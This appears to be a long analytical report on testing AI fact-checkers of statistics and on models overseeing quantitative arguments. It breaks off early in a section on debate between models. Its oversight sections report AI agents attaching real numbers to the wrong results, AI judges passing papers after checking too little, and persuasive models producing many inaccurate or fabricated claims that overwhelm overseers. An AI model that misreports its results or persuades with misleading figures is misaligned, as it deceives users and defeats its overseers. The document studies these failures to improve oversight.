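Most tests mark a model against verdicts that fact-checkers have published, but fact-checkers don't always agree with each other. *FACTors* (2025), a collection of published fact-checks, cites a study by Lim of 1,503 checks by PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker from 2013 to 2016. Only 77 overlapped, and the two organisations agreed on 49 of those, or 64%. A model that matched PolitiFact on 64% of the same claims would have agreed with it as often as the *Post* did. With so few claims, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 73%. Some of the disagreement may come from translating between the two scales, since the *Post* awards one to four "Pinocchios".

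*Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023), by contrast, cites a 2018 study by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral as evidence that fact-checking organisations typically agree very closely. That study was about rumours on Twitter, and fact-checkers probably agree more easily on whether an event happened than on whether a politician chose a fair baseline. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* itself compared volunteers who write corrections on Twitter with users who reply to tweets with links to fact-checks. The two groups reached the same majority verdict on 80.2% of the tweets that both had checked, and agreed much more often about misleading tweets than about acceptable ones.

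Raw agreement is high whenever one verdict is very common, so researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for that:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The agreement scores below use the same scale as TSVer's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In *Ev2R* (2024), annotators who gave verdicts on claims from AVeriTeC reached 0.73, close to TSVer's 0.77. Experts who checked claims in AI-written news for *NewsBench* (2026) reached only 0.39. Their written reasons showed that most of the disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard, and much less was about the facts.

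In *NewsBench*, a senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that experts had marked true but an AI judge had flagged as false. In 60% of these cases, the AI judge was right or the claim was seriously ambiguous. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. But reviewing only the disagreements favours the model, because it corrects the wrong labels that hurt the model's score and leaves those where the model made the same mistake. A fair review also needs a sample of the claims on which the model and the experts agreed.

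A published label also doesn't show whether the decision behind it was unanimous or split. At RMIT ABC Fact Check in Australia, three experts do the checking and the whole team decides the verdict, according to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025).

Errors in the labels limit the score that even a perfect checker can get. For a two-way verdict, if the model's errors are independent of the errors in the labels:

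measured accuracy = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

Here a is the model's true accuracy and q is the share of labels that are right. If 90% of the labels are right, a perfect model scores 90% and a model that is right 95% of the time scores 86%. A score of 97% on such a test would be suspicious, because the model must be reproducing some of the labellers' mistakes. It may have learned their habits or found their articles.

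### Fact-checkers mostly choose false claims

Published verdicts also cover a very unusual sample of what politicians say. *Fact-check?* (2026) analysed 115,952 verdicts from 39 organisations in FACTors and found that only 8% were "true", or 11% including "mostly true". *Are Fact-Checking Tools Helpful?* (2024) examined 272 relevant verdicts returned by Google's fact-check search, of which 217 were "false", 32 were "partly false", 22 were "unratable" and one had another rating. Fact-checkers have good reason to favour false claims, since correcting one is usually more useful than confirming a true one, but a sample with so few true claims is a poor test of a checker that will be used on ordinary speeches.

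Take a checker that catches 90% of false claims and accepts 90% of true ones. The reliability of its "false" verdicts depends on the mix of claims:

| Share of claims that are false | Share of "false" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|
| 92% | 99% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% |

The first row roughly matches the mix of true and false claims in FACTors if every rating short of "true" counts as false. A developer who tested the checker on that dataset would see almost no accurate claims marked as false. If the developer then ran it on every statistic in a parliamentary debate, and 80% of them were accurate, nearly a third of the statistics it marked as false would be accurate.

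When users asked Grok, the chatbot on X, about claims, it rated 51.4% of them as true, according to *Fact-check?*. This doesn't show that Grok is too lenient, because its users choose different posts than professional fact-checkers do.

### The CheckThat! 2025 contest

CheckThat!, a yearly academic contest in automated fact-checking, devoted one of its 2025 tasks to numerical claims. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims* (V, Setty and colleagues, 2025) reports 258 valid entries from 13 teams in English, Spanish and Arabic. The English data extended QuanTemp with new test claims. For each claim, the organisers supplied 100 pieces of evidence from a web collection that excluded fact-checking sites, and teams could also search the full collection.

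The table shows the test claims and the macro-F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100. The column for always answering "false" follows from the class counts.

| Language | True | False | Conflicting | Always "false" | Second-best team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 717 | 2,275 | 664 | 25.6 | 55.7 | 59.5 |
| Spanish | 115 | 1,539 | 152 | 30.7 | 36.0 | 50.3 |
| Arabic | 206 | 276 | Not used | 36.4 | 63.5 | 96.2 |

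The LIS team won the contest in all three languages. It used one model to write questions about each claim, a second to find evidence, and a third, with 24 billion parameters and trained on the contest's claims, to give the verdict. In English, it was the only one of ten teams to beat the organisers' earlier QuanTemp system, though not by a statistically significant margin. The lowest English score, 25.57, is exactly what a program would get by calling every claim false. In Spanish, the third-placed team scored 24.4, which was worse than calling every claim false.

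The organisers call the Arabic score of 96.15 "surprisingly high" and credit better retrieval and the absence of the "conflicting" class, which they had dropped because too few Arabic claims belonged to it. Dropping the class must have helped, but it can't fully explain the score, since the runner-up had the same two labels and finished 33 points behind. Because the score is so far above the rest, the result needs to be replicated on new claims before anyone relies on it.

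The "conflicting" class matters most for misleading statistics, and these systems were poor at recognising it. The organisers say it was hard because a model must detect that one aspect of a claim is wrong while another is right. They asked teams for separate scores on each class but ranked them only on macro-F1. LIS's macro-F1 of 50.3 in Spanish allows a rough estimate. Always answering "false" gets an F1 of 92 for false claims, and if LIS did about as well on those, its scores for "true" and "conflicting" must have averaged only about 30. Chungkham's English tests, described earlier, found F1 scores of about 31 to 40 for "conflicting".

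Most of the models in the contest date from 2024 or early 2025, so its scores don't measure the leading models of late 2026. Its evidence that a developer's own practice scores can be badly optimistic is less likely to become outdated. A team called ClaimIQ trained a model that did better than its alternatives on the practice claims, then finished ninth of ten on the test.

### Full Fact's daily questions

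Chatbots in everyday use get no ready-made pile of evidence, and their answers can change from one day to the next. In October 2026, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reported on ten weeks of asking leading chatbots the same questions every day. Staff marked the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. They used five criteria:

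- factuality: whether the claims in the answer are accurate and fairly represent the evidence
- transparency: whether the chatbot cites good sources and admits uncertainty
- timeliness: whether the information is current
- consistency: whether the answer stays materially the same over time and across different wordings
- civic responsibility: whether answers on democratic questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation

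TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on what appears to be the same study, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes gave an old figure or policy as the current one, and several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied throughout it. In a few cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

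Each of these faults would spoil a check on council tax. The 4.9% rise is for England. Scotland and Wales set their own council tax and Northern Ireland doesn't have one, so a chatbot that called 4.9% the UK average would be wrong. One that gave £2,280 as the average bill would have been correct in March 2026 but out of date in April.

The ODI, a British institute that studies the use of data, also found extremely high variance in every model's answers when it tested models on questions about UK government services. Giving the models examples made their answers shorter and less accurate, so a developer can't assume that adding worked examples to a prompt will make a checker's answers more consistent.

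Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is useful mainly for the kinds of error it identifies, because its 22 questions, only some of them about figures, are too few to estimate how often a chatbot would be wrong about statistics in general.

### Full Fact's live claims

In a separate trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact asked chatbots about claims its reporters were about to publish articles on. A reporter wrote a neutral question, put it to three Gemini models, Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5, and asked again after the article appeared. The first five months produced 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after.

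None of the 39 concerns a statistic. By subject, the list divides like this:

| Subject of the error | Number |
|---|---|
| Images and videos, such as a fake photograph of a Ryanair window | 32 |
| Other claims, such as whether Reform UK had promised to keep free prescriptions in Wales | 7 |
| Official statistics | 0 |

The zero depends on which claims the reporters happened to be checking, so it doesn't show that the chatbots were good at statistics. The list also gives only the errors, not the number of questions asked, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. That is a reasonable complaint about a test of image recognition, but it has little bearing on how a chatbot would handle a council tax table.

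For a test of statistical claims, the most useful feature of this trial is that it questioned chatbots both before and after Full Fact published its fact checks. Several chatbots corrected themselves after publication, often citing Full Fact's article. If a researcher had asked only then, those answers would have looked like successful checks. In one case, Grok corrected an invented quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

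### Measuring political slant

A checker could be accurate on average and still treat one party worse than another. Detecting this requires comparing how often the checker rejects each party's true claims and how often it accepts each party's false ones. Counting "false" verdicts isn't enough, because one party may make more false claims. Suppose that 30 of Party A's 100 claims are false and 50 of Party B's 100 are. A checker that catches 90% of false claims and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones will call 34 of A's claims false and 50 of B's, even though it treats both parties identically.

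A more direct test keeps the claim and the data the same and changes only the speaker's party. This works for a statement any party could make, such as "our council raised Band D bills by 2%", but not for "bills rose faster under Labour", because swapping the parties changes the factual claim. Abstentions and refusals should be compared in the same way, since a checker that declines to examine one side's claims is slanted even if all its verdicts are correct.

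Slant can also come from the sources. A checker that relies on a ministry's press office will tend to adopt the government's choice of baseline, even when every figure is right. Taking figures directly from the official tables avoids some of this, but the model still chooses which table and years to use. Experts can judge these choices, which a simple score can't capture. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics* describes a 15-country study in which experts assessed eight chatbots on neutrality, balance and tone as well as accuracy. According to the paper, most earlier evaluations covered a single country or a narrow political range.

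An owner's politics don't reliably predict an AI tool's verdicts. Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media platform, launched an AI search feature in August 2025 that contradicted him on some of his core policies, according to The Independent's *Trump’s new AI chatbot keeps fact-checking him*. A year later, an AI tool on a US government website also contradicted him, but its answers soon changed.

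### The US government's chatbot

On 29 September 2026 Trump launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot that answers questions using official federal sources. The chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. Reporters quickly found that it contradicted the president, including on statistics. Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) lists several such answers that CNN's fact-checker, Daniel Dale, got on the first day. The chatbot told him that grocery prices had not fallen since January 2025 and that official data didn't support Trump's claim of $21 trillion in investment. It also rejected the claim that Trump had inherited the worst inflation in history, citing a 12-month rate of 3% when he took office.

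Some answers changed within hours. According to Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, the chatbot first answered Associated Press reporters' question about the 2020 election using federal sources. When they asked again while Trump was still speaking at the launch event, it replied that it couldn't answer "political questions". Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, reports mixed results the next day. She got a refusal at about 9:15 in the morning, and so did an editor in New Jersey, but the chatbot told a colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had won. By the time her article appeared that afternoon, she was getting answers again.

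Dale said on 30 September that the chatbot would no longer answer his inflation question. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reported that on the same day the chatbot told Agence France-Presse that official consumer price data did not support "worst inflation ever". Both accounts can be true, because different users were getting different answers, and Dale asked about the rate Trump inherited while the agency asked about the whole of Biden's term. The chatbot was right to reject both claims, since the 12-month rate peaked at 9.1% in June 2022 and had reached 14.8% in 1980.

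All of that is observation, but the cause is an inference that some headlines state as fact. Fortune's headline on Weissert's article says that the White House "made the chatbot stop answering", and Raw Story's says "reprogrammed". Dale wrote only that the administration "appears to have changed" the chatbot, and the agency called the cause unclear. The White House said that the site would "continue to be updated", which neither confirms nor denies a change to the political answers.

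Lotz collected other explanations. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, suggested that these questions might be close to the model's threshold for refusing political questions, so that chance determines whether it answers. Gemini and Grok may also handle them differently, and the site can reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, founding director of the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance could be responsible, but said the site's guardrails could also be steering answers towards what the president or his party wants.

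These explanations account well for users getting different answers on the same morning, but less well for several news organisations getting refusals so soon after the first embarrassing stories. A new instruction from the site's operators would explain the refusals, but the answers came back, so the operators would have had to apply it unevenly or withdraw it. Asking the same question repeatedly could have narrowed down the cause. If the chatbot refused a question 10% of the time by chance, it would refuse five times in a row in about one of every 100,000 sets of five. The tester would have to space the questions more than two hours apart, or the five refusals might be one stored answer shown five times.

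### Building a fair test

A fair test uses claims newer than the model's training data. The tester should collect them from whole speeches, debates or press releases, without selecting the suspicious ones, so that the mix of true and false claims resembles the mix in actual use. The test needs enough claims of each verdict from each party to compare the parties. If true claims from one party are scarce, collecting over a longer period is better than adding easy ones.

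The next step is to keep the model from finding published verdicts. Full Fact's method of asking the model before the fact-check is published is the safest, but it requires a fact-checker's cooperation. CheckThat! blocked fact-checking sites, while DeVerna and colleagues did not. Blocking them helps with older claims but leaves news stories that repeat the verdict. A stricter test limits the search to pages that existed when the politician spoke and supplies the statistics as they stood that day.

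At least two people should then label each claim independently, using written rules for rounding, omissions and abstention, and a third should settle disagreements. Testers should publish the original disagreements along with the final labels. Local knowledge matters, as the errors about the UK's nations show. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* offers a model, because journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages.

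Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes its aim as a public benchmark that others can audit. But published questions can enter the training data of later models. One compromise is to publish the method and old questions while keeping the current ones secret.

A single score for the whole check won't show a developer what to fix. The tester can score each step separately by giving the model the correct results of the steps before it:

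| Step | What the model receives | What the tester scores |
|---|---|---|
| Split the claim | The claim, speaker and date | Components found, missed and invented |
| Find the series | The correct components | The table, column and codes |
| Choose the dates | The correct series | Whether the chosen dates include those that change the verdict |
| Look for omissions | The correct series and dates | Decisive omissions found, and trivial ones raised |
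| Compute | The correct table and formula | Whether the result is within the rounding tolerance |
| Give a verdict | All the correct findings | The label, or a justified abstention |

The complete check still needs its own score, because small errors accumulate. If each of the six steps succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, all six succeed about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). Each step would have to succeed more than 99% of the time for the whole check to reach 95%. Real failures are not independent, however. A wrong step also sometimes leads to the right verdict by luck, so the tester should count how many correct verdicts rest on the wrong figures.

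Each claim needs several runs, in fresh conversations and with more than one wording. An average of 90% over all the runs could mean that the checker gets the same 90% of claims right every time, or that it has a 90% chance of getting any claim right on each run. In the second case, it would get only about 59% of the claims right in all five of five runs. The tester should report the share of claims the checker gets right in every run as well as the average, and record whether each answer came from the website or the API.

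### How certain the result is

Suppose a checker gets 90 out of 100 claims right. Its true accuracy on similar claims could be somewhat higher or lower, and a 95% confidence interval gives a range for it. One good method, the Wilson interval, uses the share of correct verdicts (p), the number of claims (n) and z = 1.96:

centre = (p + z² / 2n) / (1 + z² / n)

margin = z × √(p(1 − p) / n + z² / 4n²) / (1 + z² / n)

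If a checker gets 90 of 100 claims right, the centre is 88.5% and the margin is 6.0 points, so the interval runs from about 83% to 94%. Another checker that scored 86 on a different 100 claims might well be better. With 900 right out of 1,000, the interval narrows to 88% to 92%.

We can learn very little about a checker's accuracy from a small test. PolitiFact's *Can ChatGPT fact-check?* tested ChatGPT on 40 claims in 2023. If a checker got half the claims right on a test of that size, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%.

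Dividing the claims between parties increases the uncertainty. Suppose the 90 correct verdicts consist of 48 out of 50 for one party and 42 out of 50 for the other. The data are consistent with a true gap of anything from about zero to 25 points, so the observed gap of 12 points does not establish slant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 90% and 85% accuracy, a tester would need nearly 700 claims from each party. A test that changes only the speaker's name needs far fewer, because it compares verdicts on the same claim.

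Rare errors are also easy to miss. If a checker rejects none of 50 true claims, its real rate of false accusations could still be as high as about 6%. When a test finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of claims gives a rough upper limit on the error rate.

Repeated runs don't solve this shortage. Asking 22 questions every day for ten weeks gives 1,540 answers per chatbot, but answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. If r is the correlation between them:

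effective number of answers = total answers / (1 + (answers per question − 1) × r)

With r at 0.5, the 1,540 answers carry about as much information about overall accuracy as 43 independent ones. With r at 0.9, they carry about as much as 24, which is barely more than the number of questions. Repeating the questions daily is a good way to test whether a chatbot's answers change, but measuring how often it is right requires more claims.

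## Using models to oversee quantitative arguments

A budget speech or a party's policy paper usually links several numbers and draws a conclusion from them. An overseer is a model that judges whether such an argument, written by a person or another model, is sound. It has to check that each figure is correct, that the figures are consistent with each other, and that they support the conclusion.

For example, someone could argue from correct figures as follows:

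1. The average Band D bill in England rose by 4.9% in 2026-27.
2. The total that councils plan to raise from council tax rose by 6.1%.
3. Councils must therefore be collecting the difference through charges that don't appear in the average bill.

MHCLG's figures support the first two statements, so a checker that took the claims one at a time would accept both. The conclusion is wrong because the number of Band D equivalent homes also grew, by 1.2%:

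1.0488 (average bill) × 1.0116 (number of homes) = 1.0610 (total raised)

To discover that there is no hidden charge, the overseer needs a figure that the argument never mentions and has to work out how the other two figures relate to it. The meaning of a term can also shift during a long argument.

The model that writes a quantitative argument may be more capable than the overseer, or trained to persuade. Such a model can produce more figures than the overseer can check well, and it can support a weak conclusion with real numbers from an unsuitable source. AI safety researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of supervising systems whose work the supervisor finds hard to evaluate.

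### How errors add up

The error rates in this part are illustrations, not measurements. Suppose an overseer judges each claim correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent. For an argument with eight claims, the chance that it judges all eight correctly is:

0.9⁸ = 0.43

It therefore makes at least one mistake in more than half of such arguments. To get all eight claims right 90% of the time, it would need to be 98.7% accurate on each claim.

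False alarms add up in the same way. If the overseer wrongly flags 15% of sound claims and rejects any argument that contains a flagged claim, it will reject 73% of arguments made up of eight sound claims (1 − 0.85⁸). It would then reject long, careful arguments more often than short, vague ones.

Now suppose the overseer examines 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong. It catches 80% of the wrong ones and flags 15% of the sound ones:

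| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound claims | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| All claims | 215 | 785 | 1,000 |

Of the 215 claims the overseer flags, only 80 (37%) are wrong. Anyone who published every flag would wrongly criticise 135 sound claims. The overseer is still useful for deciding which claims a person should check first, because a random sample of 215 claims would contain only about 22 wrong ones.

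Adding a second overseer seems an obvious remedy, but its value depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose the second has the same error rates, and a claim counts as flagged only if both models flag it:

| Second overseer | Wrong claims flagged | Sound claims flagged | Share of alarms justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 135 | 37% |
| Makes independent errors | 64 | 20 | 76% |
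| Makes identical errors | 80 | 135 | 37% |

If the two models' errors were independent, only 4 of the 100 wrong claims would get past both, compared with 20 if their errors were identical. Each of those 20 would have the approval of two overseers instead of one. The shared mistakes in the Dutch test showed that real models fall somewhere between these extremes.

### Statistics that look rigorous but are impossible

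*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, June 2026) tested whether models notice impossible statistics when they combine several sources. Each model read a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated the same quantity, then gave its own estimate. The quantity was customer retention, the return on advertising, or the prevalence of a disease. One source, an analyst, could disagree with the others. Pradhan and Goley varied how the analyst presented the estimate, from a bare number to a full description of the method with supporting statistics.

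Some of those statistics could not have come from the study that the analyst described. One message gave a retention rate of 75% from a sample of 2,400, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. The normal margin for such a sample is:

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) = 1.7 percentage points

The interval should therefore run from about 73.3% to 76.7%. An interval as narrow as the analyst's would need a sample of about eight million.

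The flaw in the advertising message was harder to spot. The analyst had compared seven regions with the adverts to seven without, and reported a p-value of 0.00003. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the adverts made no difference. There are only 3,432 ways to choose which seven of the 14 regions get the adverts, so the analyst's test can't give a p-value below 1/3,432, or 0.00029. In the disease message, the analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between two measures that are too unreliable to correlate so closely.

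To measure how far a model followed the analyst, the researchers used this score:

influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's figure − average of the others)

The influence score is 0 if the model went with the other sources and 1 if it adopted the analyst's figure. In one trial, the other sources put retention at about 82% and the analyst put it at 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the analyst's interval "seems unrealistically precise", but still estimated 52% to 55%, which gives an influence score of about 0.86.

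The researchers also showed each model the analyst's claim alone and asked for a statistical review. The table gives the influence scores when nobody else in the thread agreed with the analyst, followed by how often each model identified the specific flaw in a review:

| Model | Influence with valid statistics | Influence with impossible statistics | Flaw found: retention | Flaw found: advertising | Flaw found: disease |
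|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 100% | 15% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 100% | 7% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 100% | 0% | 84% |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 95% | 1% | 93% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 97% | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 100% | 23% | 20% |

Every model found the impossible confidence interval almost every time when it reviewed the claim alone, but the models rarely questioned impossible figures while combining sources. Adding valid statistics to a description of the method increased the analyst's influence on the estimates, and impossible statistics produced about 74% of that increase. Even when the three Claude models did question the retention interval, they endorsed the analyst in 48% to 77% of cases.

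Asking for a review created the opposite problem. All six models criticised every valid claim as well, so their objections didn't help to show whether a claim was sound. In the illustration with 1,000 claims, a reviewer like this would catch all 100 wrong claims but also object to the 900 correct ones. Some of the criticism may have been fair, since any study has limitations, but an overseer has to distinguish a limitation from an error that invalidates the result.

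The advertising flaw shows how little a panel of models can add. The six models came from four families, but the best found the flaw in only 23% of its reviews and two never found it, so a majority vote would almost always have missed it.

Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist of the exact tests to apply. They conclude that even this produced blanket scepticism, because every model that was less influenced by the impossible statistics was also less influenced by the valid ones. The results for the stronger models are more encouraging, because their influence scores fell further for impossible statistics than for valid ones. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.48 to 0.26 for impossible statistics and from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones. Opus 4.5's fell from 0.67 to 0.28 and from 0.68 to 0.50, respectively. The three weaker models' scores either hardly changed or rose.

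A checklist that names the error in advance is unrealistic for most research, as the researchers acknowledge. It is more realistic for official statistics, where a checker knows beforehand that parts should add up to totals and that a growth rate should match its two end points. Software can run those tests, so they don't depend on the model's recall. All six models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, which may be better at applying relevant knowledge.

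### Tracing every number in a long document

The most recent evidence on overseeing whole documents comes from research papers that AI agents wrote. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, October 2026) studied a benchmark in which nine agents each ran their own experiments and tried to write fifteen papers. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed only 21 of the 135 papers for integrity. The researchers asked whether the agents had invented their numbers or attached real numbers to the wrong results.

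People labelled a sample of claims by looking for each number in the agent's files. Of 211 claims that reported a result, 158 had proper support and 53 did not. In 47 of those 53, the number was in the files but belonged to something else, such as a different experiment or a single run that the paper presented as an average. After correcting for how they had drawn the sample, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported claims were of this kind. The rest had no source in the files, but they weren't necessarily invented, because an agent might have calculated a value without saving it.

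Misattribution, like the wrong-row errors described earlier, defeats the simplest kind of check, which is to search the source for the number. The researchers therefore built a program that makes three tests:

1. It finds every value in the result files that rounds to the number in the paper.
2. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels attached to each matching value, and requires enough overlap.
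3. It repeats the comparison with ten slightly different numbers, and certifies the original only if it matches better than all of them.

In one paper, an agent reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the program did not certify the result.

The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the text around each number and the three most promising entries from the files, and asked it to judge the same claims:

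| Method | Supported claims accepted (of 158) | Unsupported claims accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the number anywhere | 158 | 50 |
| Program with all three tests | 78 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 150 | 19 |

Opus 5.5 accepted nearly all the supported claims but also more than a third of the unsupported ones. All 19 unsupported claims it accepted used real numbers from the wrong place. The program was much stricter, but it also certified only half of the supported claims.

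The model and the code worked well together because they make different kinds of mistake. Of the 129 claims that the researchers had not used for tuning, both accepted 52, and 51 of those had proper support. However, the pair confirmed only those 51 of the 94 supported claims in that group. The result is much better evidence for pairing a model with code than for pairing two models.

Most of the claims that the program could not certify were sound, including 19 of 31 in the final sample. An overseer that reported uncertified claims as false would have been wrong about most of them.

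#### The verdict depends on the judge

Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, grade 30 of the papers using the same instructions and criteria as the first, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra passed 6 of the 30 and Opus 5.5 passed 12. They disagreed on 8 papers. The two judges ran in different software, which may explain part of the gap.

Each judge was very consistent when it graded the same paper again, so rerunning either one would not have revealed the disagreement. It is unclear which judge was right, because no person gave a verdict on the whole papers. Both judges rated the OpenAI agents' papers as the cleanest, which makes it less likely that GPT-6 Astra was simply favouring its own company's models. If the judges were checking a politician's argument, the choice of judge could determine whether the argument passed or led to a public accusation.

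An overseer can also pass a document after checking too little of it. GPT-6 Astra applied an average of 2.4 criteria about tracing numbers to each paper. It rated the Opus 5.5 agent's papers highly, but the program certified only 14% of their numbers, compared with 76% for the best agent. One explanation is that Opus 5.5 reported its headline results correctly and was less careful with the rest. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis that needs more labelled claims to test. If it is right, checking a party's most prominent figures would be a poor guide to the accuracy of the rest.

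### Judging the reasoning behind a verdict

An overseer may also have to judge another model's reasoning about a claim. Chungkham and colleagues describe a failure they call reasoning drift, in which a model starts correctly but then misreads some of the evidence and abandons the right answer. They found it in about 34% of 100 sampled claims from QuanTemp. GPT-4o mini did the first round of labelling, and two people corrected its labels, which were only 69% accurate.

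One claim was that the Republican Party's 1956 platform supported equal pay, the minimum wage and several other policies. The evidence supported this but also mentioned a similar passage from 1928. In nine out of ten attempts, the model treated the second date as a contradiction and labeled the claim "conflicting", so taking the most common answer would not have corrected the error.

The researchers' remedy is a form of test-time scaling, which means spending more computation on each question when the model answers it. It is the best-of-ten method mentioned earlier, with a small second model, the verifier, scoring each line of reasoning. These are the macro-F1 scores on QuanTemp, out of 100, from September 2025:

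| How the final answer is chosen | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 44.8 | 47.3 |
| Most common verdict in ten attempts | 46.2 | 45.1 |
| Verifier picks from ten attempts | 53.2 | 49.2 |
| Verifier picks, for complex claims only | 53.9 | 51.0 |
| Perfect choice from ten attempts | 72.9 | 66.0 |

Using a verifier helped both models, while voting hardly helped one and hurt the other. The last row is an upper limit that overstates the models' ability, because with only three possible verdicts, ten varied attempts will often include the right one by luck.

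The verifier's training also has a weakness. The researchers counted a line of reasoning as good if it ended in the same verdict as the human fact-checkers, even if it used the wrong year and reached that verdict by chance. The verifier therefore learned to predict whether an answer is likely to be right, which doesn't fully test whether the argument behind it is sound.

#### CheckThat! 2026

The 2026 CheckThat! contest turned this method into a public task. Teams received 20 lines of reasoning by GPT-4o mini for each training claim, along with evidence from the web (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026, *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*). For new claims, their systems had to rank the lines of reasoning by usefulness and then give a verdict. The data contained about 8,000 claims in English, 3,260 in Arabic and 2,808 in Spanish.

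The final score gave equal weight to macro-F1 and Recall@5, the share of a claim's useful lines of reasoning that the system placed in its top five. As in the earlier research, a line of reasoning was useful if it led to the correct verdict.

*DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Sinha and Shrestha, July 2026) reports one team's test results. The team's best English system used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model trained for mathematics, and had a macro-F1 of 59.0. Its F1 was 88.8 on false claims but only 12.7 on "conflicting" ones, where a much simpler system based on word counts and matching numbers scored 18.0. Splitting claims into parts lowered the best system's macro-F1 to 55.8.

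Its Recall@5 was 24.8%. If a claim has 20 lines of reasoning, a random ranking would put a quarter of the useful ones in the top five, on average. The comparison is rough, because the organisers removed duplicates and some claims may have had no useful reasoning. Still, the score is no evidence that the system could tell good reasoning from bad. According to Sinha and Shrestha, the model's input included only the claim and the verdict that the reasoning had reached, not the reasoning itself.

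A better test of an overseer would plant one known error in each of several sound arguments and score whether the overseer finds it. This would give credit for identifying the error rather than for guessing that the argument is flawed. It would also reveal the kinds of error that *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) identifies in a one-billion-parameter verifier, which sometimes failed to combine information from several sentences and sometimes rejected claims even though most of their parts were supported.

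### Persuasive authors

An author who wants to persuade has a reason to include many figures, which makes an overseer's job harder. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. The models were most persuasive when they were told to use facts and evidence. With those instructions, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

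In the conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, the models made an average of 22.1 claims, and 29.7% were inaccurate. Across all conversations, they made an average of 5.6 claims, and 16.0% were inaccurate. This works out to between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation in the first group, compared with about one overall. An overseer that judges each claim correctly 90% of the time would judge all 22 correctly in only about 10% of the conversations in the first group.

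Removing the errors might not make the text much less persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims seems to have mattered more than whether they were accurate, so a selective argument made entirely of accurate figures could be just as persuasive.

There were too many conversations for people to check, so the researchers also used models to check them. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims, and a version with web search rated the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers then assessed 198 messages. Their average ratings correlated with the model's at 0.84 for accuracy and 0.87 for the number of claims, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

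Those results are strong, but they don't show that the model was right about individual claims. A checker that rated every message 20 points too high could still have a correlation of 1. The researchers also chose the 198 messages so that their accuracy was spread evenly from 0 to 100. Most messages in the study were fairly accurate, and a wider spread tends to raise a correlation. All 198 came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the test can't show whether the checker was equally good on text from the more persuasive models. This kind of checking is better suited to comparing large groups of conversations than to judging one politician's speech.

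### Debate between models

One way to help a judge who knows less than the author is to have a second model argue the other side. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with 121 claims about Covid-19. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In others, a single copy argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views on Covid-19 and half sceptics.

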